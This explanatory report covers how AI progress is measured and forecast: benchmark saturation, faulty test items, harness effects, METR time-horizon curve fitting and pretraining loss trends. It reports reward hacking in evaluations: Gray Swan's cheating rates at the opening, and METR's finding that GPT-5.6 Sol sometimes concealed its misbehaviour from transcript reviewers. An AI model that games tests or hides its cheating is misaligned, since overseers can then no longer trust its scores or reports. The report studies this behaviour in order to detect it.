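But newer models don't always cheat more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scenarios differ from METR's tasks, so the rates can't show whether OpenAI's models improved after Sol. Because the rates differ so much between companies, a test that misses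 cheating would inflate some companies' scores much more than others'.

### Saturation and tests that run out

Saturation is the flattening of a benchmark as the best models approach its maximum score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is, using 60 text-only benchmarks drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark, they compared the best score with the fifth-best and calculated an index:

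saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is too small to tell the models apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, the range defined as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The count depends heavily on a choice in the formula. To keep the number of questions from dominating the result, the team treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. When the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, counting the test as 20 questions gives an index of 0.95. Using all 400 gives 0.38, which would be only moderate saturation.

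The team also tested five hypotheses about why benchmarks saturate.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, with 52 public tests and 8 private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | They were more often saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Unclear, because the synthetic tests are recent. Expert-made tests did better than crowdsourced ones |
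| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Saturated share rises from 43% of tests under two years old to 55% of those over five, though the trend isn't statistically significant. Citations had no significant effect after accounting for age |

In a combined analysis, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap in scores. The result for private tests doesn't show that keeping a test private is useless. The study included only eight of them, so it could easily have missed a difference, and even a test that never leaks will saturate once models master it.

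Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models score about the same but well below the maximum. Five models bunched at 97% probably have little left to gain on the test. If they were bunched at 40%, they might have hit a real limit, though a noisy test could produce the same pattern. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. Someone who cites the 29 benchmarks as evidence of a slowdown therefore has to check the underlying scores. Even real stagnation can end, since scores may spread out again when new kinds of model, such as reasoning models, take the test.

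METR's task suite no longer has enough long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's chart can keep rising even when its suite has too few long tasks, because the fitted curve can extend beyond the tasks. The estimate then depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve, and errors in the human task times matter more. These errors flatten the fitted curve, which overstates the 50% horizon of a model that succeeds on most of the suite, because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about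 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The error grows as models' horizons approach the length of the suite's longest tasks, so it would make recent progress look faster than it was. With a doubling time of four months, a 30% correction equals about two months of growth.

### Faulty questions

If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong on one question in five, a model that answers half the questions correctly scores 40%, and one that answers them all correctly scores 80%. Every gain looks a fifth smaller than it is, and scores can't rise above 80%, which people may mistake for the limit of the models.

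OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for changes the description didn't include, such as two other repairs that the original programmer had made at the same time.

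These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The six-month rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is impressive against that limit, because it cut the gap from about 9 points to 3. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible, apparently with help from leaks. Faulty tests held the score down and contamination pushed it up, and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to work out which effect was larger.

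Epoch AI found even more errors in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, after people had checked the flagged problems, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the share with errors as 42%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

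Correcting a benchmark can create a false jump in progress if someone combines old and new scores in one series. Epoch reduced that risk by scoring a selection of earlier models on the corrected problems. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore made models look weaker at mathematics than they were.

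### The harness

The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory and prompts. Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model's score depends partly on how few actions it takes compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

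| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The reported gain was 92 points. With the Standard harness for both models, it was 55, so the change of harness accounted for the other 37. A gain of 55 points between successive models is still very large.

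OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when a game ran long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI wanted a better score for its model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

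Keeping the same harness makes a comparison between models fairer, but it can eventually make progress appear to have stalled when it hasn't. If developers train each new model to rely on features the harness lacks, the test will increasingly understate what newer models can do. Updating the harness with every release can make models appear to improve faster than they do, because people may mistake better software for a better model. Testing both the old and the new model on both harnesses would show how much each change contributed.

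Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If others can reproduce this result, an earlier model could already master the games with the right harness, and Astra's 99.9% would be little evidence of how far the models themselves had advanced. But testing the model and harness together is the right way to measure what users can do with AI.

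### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to check a gain is to give the old and new models a fresh test of the same ability. Suppose an old model scores 60% on a public benchmark and a new one scores 80%. If they score 50% and 70% on equally hard new questions, the public scores were inflated but the gain was real. If they score 50% and 55%, most of the gain probably came from something other than improved ability.

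However, new questions may be harder. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified got about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended. Pro draws on more varied code, and OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in it. But NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. If models failed all the broken tasks, that alone would lower a score of 70% to 49%. The remaining drop of 26 points could come from harder tasks, less contamination or both.

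Human scores can help control for difficulty. Models scored lower on the newer AIME competition, a drop that prompted Apple's puzzle study, and human scores made it unlikely that harder questions were the cause. The Arena experiment has an even better control, because the researchers changed only the training data. That change more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but hardly helped on other tasks.

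Researchers can also alter old questions, for instance by changing the names and numbers. A model that has memorised an answer should then fail, but one that has learned a set procedure for that type of question may still pass. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, and the 14 built from templates weren't significantly less saturated than the rest.

Private test sets make it harder for answers to get into training data, but they also make errors harder for outsiders to spot. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and 42% of them had errors. A developer may still see private questions when someone tests a model on the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that when a company connects its model to Chatbot Arena through its own servers, it can collect every request the model receives there.

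Reading transcripts of a model's work can catch cheating that doesn't show in the final score. METR runs each task six times. Software and people look for suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then check them. This works less well if a model conceals what it did, and METR reported that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

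Independent reruns make it harder for a company to choose a flattering version or harness, if the tester publishes every result. For this reason, Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to ban companies from withdrawing scores. But outside testers often depend on companies for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

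METR confirmed an earlier gain with new evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes far longer tasks than the original and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, so the earlier growth wasn't just a product of the old tasks.

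Models did much worse when the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. These results show how well models do such work, but not how quickly they are improving at it.

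## Telling a plateau from an exponential in a short series

Even with accurate scores, a few years of data may not show whether growth is about to level off, because the early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential. The logistic function from METR's formula, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), is a sigmoid with its midpoint at x = 0. The exponential eˣ is larger by a factor of 1 + eˣ, which is close to 1 when x is well below zero. At x = −2, the sigmoid is only 12% lower than the exponential.

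In the invented example below, a time horizon at first doubles every seven months, so one unit of x is about ten months. The exponential keeps growing, while the sigmoid levels off at 1,000 minutes.

| Months from the midpoint | Exponential (minutes) | Sigmoid (minutes) | Sigmoid lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 18 | 18 | 2% |
| −30 | 50 | 47 | 5% |
| −20 | 135 | 119 | 12% |
| −10 | 368 | 269 | 27% |
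| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| +10 | 2,718 | 731 | 73% |

A 12% gap is too small to detect in METR's data. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which is as large as the gap at the midpoint. Averaging over several models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent, because METR tests them all on the same tasks.

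The midpoint is the sigmoid's inflection point, where the number of minutes gained each month stops rising and starts to fall. By then, percentage growth has dropped to half its early rate, so a doubling time that started at seven months has reached 14 months.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid in METR's original study, but put its inflection point far in the future. Ge and his co-authors, at the University of Pennsylvania, used 15 frontier models from METR's data, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted this curve:

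horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it bends. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out.

Their second model separates the ability of the underlying language model from what training in reasoning adds:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

One forecast models base ability and reasoning as separate sigmoids and multiplies them, because reasoning is of little use without a good base model but makes a good one much better. It estimates the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

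Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, more slowly after each inflection point, and hardly at all after the last. Percentage growth can only fall in this simplified version, because each sigmoid's percentage growth can only fall. It therefore can't reproduce the apparent speed-up of 2024, whereas the fitted version can because its reasoning term starts near zero and adds growth later.

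The paper's evidence for the sigmoid is that it fits the data closely. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential and 204 for the two-part model. If the units are minutes, the typical errors are about 5, 18 and 14 minutes respectively. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors on the same models they used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. Extra flexibility nearly always reduces errors measured this way, whether or not the curve predicts well.

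A bigger problem is that they measured errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. Suppose a curve predicts a one-minute horizon for an early model whose actual horizon is 10 seconds. The prediction is wrong by a factor of six, but the squared error is only 0.7. If the curve predicts 150 minutes for a recent model whose actual horizon is 173, it is off by only 13%, but the squared error is 529. Fitting in minutes therefore lets the last few models determine the shape of the curve.

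Those few models can't settle the question. The table compares their measured horizons with an exponential and a straight line, both drawn through the first and last points. The three middle values come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts.

| Model | Measured (minutes) | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| o3, April 2025 | 92 | 71 | 91 |
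| Grok 4, July 2025 | 110 | 100 | 123 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 137 | 113 | 134 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 | 173 | 173 |

The straight line is closer than the exponential, and the sigmoid did so well because its middle is nearly straight. However, the exponential is off by at most a factor of 1.3, well within METR's usual error.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison between the curves unfair, describe continued exponential improvement as plausible, and say they want to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 keeps that disclaimer but has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The original title, which was a question, fits the analysis better.

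### The ceiling and what came next

The paper doesn't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but a sigmoid's ceiling is always twice its value at the inflection point. The measured values for o3 and Grok 4 put the horizon on 6 June 2025 at about 103 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

A sigmoid with that ceiling and a horizon of 41 minutes in December 2024 must have doubled about every three months early on, but METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. The curve also implies a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second for GPT-2, but the shortest tasks in METR's suite take people about a second. Fitting the curve in raw minutes hardly penalises this error.

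METR had measured a model above the ceiling before the preprint appeared. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this one result was too uncertain to refute the curve.

Later results are harder to compare because METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and corrected its method on 3 March. The old method penalized steep curves to stop the fit from reacting too strongly to a few results. The penalty made the curve of success against task length too flat for every model, which raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. With both changes, the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 minutes to 293.

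METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would change the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, its top model at the time. The noise adjustment in the table is meant to remove the effect of errors in the human task times.

| Estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Ceiling implied by the sigmoid | about 3 h 30 min |
| Opus 4.6, new suite, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
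| Opus 4.6, private tasks only, lowest noise-adjusted estimate | 5 h 9 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h |

Even the lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above the ceiling. Refitting the sigmoid to the new suite would change the ceiling somewhat, but the simple curve that inflects in June 2025 is almost certainly wrong. METR has since put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the edge of what its suite can measure.

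The exponential with a seven-month doubling time didn't predict this either. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have reached only about six hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential up to that date, so it was also too low. Its central claim, that growth will flatten after mid-2026, could still be right.

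METR's suite can't be used to tell a plateau from an exponential, because even the expanded version was nearly saturated by February, according to a progress report by METR (2026). METR's (2026) June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fit either view, since 11.3 hours would suggest a plateau but the 71 hours without cheating attempts would not. Later evaluations by Kinniment and colleagues are some evidence against a general plateau, since some abilities kept improving exponentially.

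### How long to expect a trend to last

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is the best-known reply to the Wharton paper. It shows that the next model after the analysis landed far above the fitted curve, and compares the paper with two other sets of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power was about to do the same. The essay accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that this is no reason to expect growth to end now. Its example of growth that did end is the airspeed record. Propellers gave way to jets and then to ramjets, but nobody paid for anything faster after about 3,500 km/h.

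According to the essay, anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, predicts that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers won't be able to keep expanding it as fast.

For people without such an explanation, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend of unknown cause will typically last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and its chance of lasting at least two more years was 7 ÷ (7 + 2), or 78%.

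This result depends on the trend's age, which the essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was the speed-up of 2024, the trend was only two years old, and the chance of another change within two years was 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. That change could be a further speed-up rather than a plateau. Lindy's law is a reasonable check on certainty that a plateau is imminent, but it can't replace evidence about what drives progress.

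*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that the horizon data alone can do little to narrow the forecasts. It reanalyses METR's results with a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and finds that four different shapes for the growth of ability fit about equally well.

| Shape of growth in ability | One-month horizon at 50% success | 125-year horizon at 50% success |
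|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (growth keeps accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter who appears to work on METR's estimates objected that the analysis had left out models from before 2024, and that some of the shapes probably wouldn't fit them. The author added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although no smooth curve fitted the bend in the data well. The author also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date, but the data did not constrain that date at all. People who forecast from METR's chart are therefore relying mostly on their prior beliefs about the curve's shape.

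### Epoch's test of eight curves

A fairer way to compare curves is to hide some of the data and see which curve predicts it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with data from 2023 onwards.

1. Epoch chose four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.
2. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series. For the ECI, the first fit used only data up to June 2024.
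3. It used each curve to predict the next six months and recorded the size of the errors. Epoch had picked six months in advance as its main test.
4. It added one more observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. This procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation.
5. It removed individual observations or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would win.

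The first of the eight curves was a single straight line, which represents steady progress. Another had one line for reasoning models and one for other models, and a third could bend at most once. The other five could steepen over time, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch concluded that progress had sped up but couldn't determine the current rate exactly.

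WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which Epoch thinks may be unlike the conditions developers train them for. The series also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

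The test is good evidence against the claim that progress had slowed by early 2026 on these three measures. It is weaker evidence about a coming plateau, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling, and only the two made of separate lines could show slower growth later in the series. Curves that eventually diverge widely can also make similar predictions over six months. Epoch hid later data from each fit, but its researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they decided to give them their own line.

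### Looking for a breakpoint

In a breakpoint test, researchers fit two straight lines that meet at one date, choosing the date and both slopes that best fit the data. Ho and colleagues did this with frontier models on the original scale of Epoch's index. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just below the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for declaring an acceleration.

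The estimated date is also slightly early for the usual explanation, reasoning models, since o1-preview didn't come out until September 2024. The estimate may be a few months off. Every model that set a record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so reasoning is a likely cause of at least the later growth.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months if all models sped up. But when the rate hadn't changed, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate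 further.

Epoch's later test strengthens the case for a speed-up in 2024, but it isn't independent of the earlier test, because both use the ECI. People have since reported another break in late 2025. TasteVal reports a break in compute saved but no significant one in final results. Infobae reports that METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own index from October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

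### Common traps

Choosing a start date after looking at the data can create a trend. Suppose horizons really double every six months, but METR underestimated one model's horizon by half. A chart that starts with that model shows three doublings in the first year instead of two, which makes the doubling time four months. Over four years, the same error would shorten it only to about 5.3 months. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had six data points when it first suggested that doublings had sped up to every three to five months in 2024. Sceptics can make the same mistake by starting with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, because under METR's usual rule the horizon didn't grow between that model and Sol in June.

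The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even with the same start date. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty and therefore follow a slightly different trend. The March correction changes the estimated pace less than its size suggests. Lowering the last point by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which over two years would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

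A handful of tasks can greatly change one model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths in which models were then improving, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon noticeably. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the public tasks, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks it had done very well on. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

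The formula can also produce a shorter horizon from better results. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the horizon.

Many charts include only models that set a record, which can hide a slowdown. If no model beats the record for a year, the chart gains no points and the fitted line keeps its old slope. A lucky result also sets a record more easily than an unlucky one, so the latest point is often too high. Epoch filled the gaps by carrying the best score forward each day until a model beat it. In another version, it drew a straight line between records so that a cluster of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held in both versions, and when it used only the major numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google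 DeepMind.

Trying many curves creates the same problem as searching many benchmarks. With eight curves, four measures and four ways of preparing the data, Epoch had 128 combinations, and some would favour acceleration by luck. If researchers publish only the best-looking curve, readers can't tell how many others failed. The risk is much smaller when researchers report all the results and choose the main test beforehand, as Epoch did with its six-month window.

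### How long a slowdown would take to show

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. Suppose METR's horizon has been doubling every four months, or 0.25 doublings a month, and the rate suddenly halves to 0.125. Suppose also that METR tests a new leading model every two months. An error of about a factor of two in each direction corresponds to a standard deviation of half a doubling per model. The uncertainty in the new rate is then:

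standard error = 0.5 ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the test dates from their average)

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting a change 2.8 times the standard error. Seven models over 12 months aren't quite enough to detect the halving, which is a change of 0.125 doublings a month. With eight models over 14 months, the squared distances add up to 168 and the standard error is 0.039, so the test can detect a change as small as 0.108 doublings a month.

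| Change in the rate | Time to detect it | With half as much error per model |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 8 months | 4 months |
| Rate falls by half | 14 months | 8 months |
| Rate falls by a quarter | 22 months | 14 months |

These times are optimistic because the calculation assumes that people know the old rate exactly, that they know when the slowdown began, and that errors in different models' scores are independent. Checking after every release and stopping at the first significant result would also raise the false alarm rate above 5%. But people could notice a slowdown sooner if it appeared on several measures with different tasks.

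One disappointing quarter is far too short to show that the growth rate has halved. If it halved in November 2026, when the AI100 panel published its warning about scaling, this test would probably not show it before January 2028. METR would also need much longer tasks. At the old rate, a horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 136 hours in 14 months, so telling the two rates apart would require tasks that take a skilled person more than three working weeks.

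## Whether more compute still buys capability

Knowing what drives a trend makes it easier to judge how long the trend will last. Compute is the best-studied driver of AI progress, because developers can estimate before a training run how well the model will predict text. But until November 2026, outsiders had few figures from frontier models to check whether larger runs still produced more capable models.

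### The scaling law

To calculate pretraining loss, researchers take a text the model hasn't seen, find the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, and average these over the whole text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described how the loss falls as models grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

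L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 from more than 400 training runs.

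Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes 100 times the compute. The formula then gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.184 | |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.814 | 0.123 |
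| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.752 | 0.061 |

Each step takes 100 times as much compute as the last and brings half the gain, so the gain per FLOP falls about 200-fold each time. The law holds exactly throughout the table, so diminishing returns alone don't show that it has failed.

Even a loss clearly above the predicted one might only mean that the prediction was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants. With theirs, going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.088 instead of 0.123. A developer who trusted the original constants could see an improvement nearly 30% smaller than predicted and wrongly conclude that scaling was breaking down.

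Scaling could also stop working even if loss kept falling as scaling laws predict, because lower loss might no longer bring new abilities or the next increase in compute might cost too much.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The November 2024 reports about Orion described how good the model seemed to OpenAI employees but did not give its loss. Obsolete recounts that Altman had told staff that May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. It reportedly fell short of that expectation, though it was better at language tasks, and it may have cost more to run.

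Employees were comparing it with the hundredfold step in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but outsiders didn't know how much compute Orion had used. If Orion used only ten times as much as GPT-4, the law predicts a much smaller gain. In the table above, a tenfold step from the 70-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.072, less than a third of the 0.247 from the hundredfold step before it. Expectations were also extremely high. Sevilla told TIME that people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

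OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its published scores are more informative than the leaks. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% and GPT-4o scored 53.6%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, beat both, with 87.3% on AIME and 79.7% on GPQA. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months.

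GPT-4.5 looks most like a case in which scaling works but costs too much. The bigger model was better, but OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to get higher scores. Loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026 support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model at least a year newer. The large training run therefore reached that loss well before OpenAI's other models.

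Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into further training of a smaller model. GPT-5's poor reception is therefore weak evidence about whether larger pretraining runs still improve models. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 figures as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning.

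That also changes how to read Sutskever's statement that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's base models (the models after pretraining) did stop improving for most of that period. This could be because bigger runs brought no improvement, or because OpenAI released few models from bigger runs. GPT-4.5 is evidence for the second explanation.

### The loss figures of 2026

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for the same average. All 13 models were tested on one fixed set of text that OpenAI had taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. The last column below converts the loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token,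 assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's first groundbreaking results on open maths problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the slower rate, the loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to early 2026, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone.

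The METR chart of loss against release date is strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had permanently stopped improving. It is weaker evidence about the scaling law, which relates loss to model size and data, because better algorithms could lower the loss with no extra compute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

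In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thinks public information already explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model internally named Spud then arrived around March 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its backlog of improvements and use the computing power it had built up. gw estimates five or six months between Spud and the next big model, enough time for a training run of three or four months.

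gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and doesn't claim to know that it's true. It makes a prediction, though. A backlog runs out, so the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fast rate should continue or increase. Figures for the compute behind each model could help settle the matter sooner, because they would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

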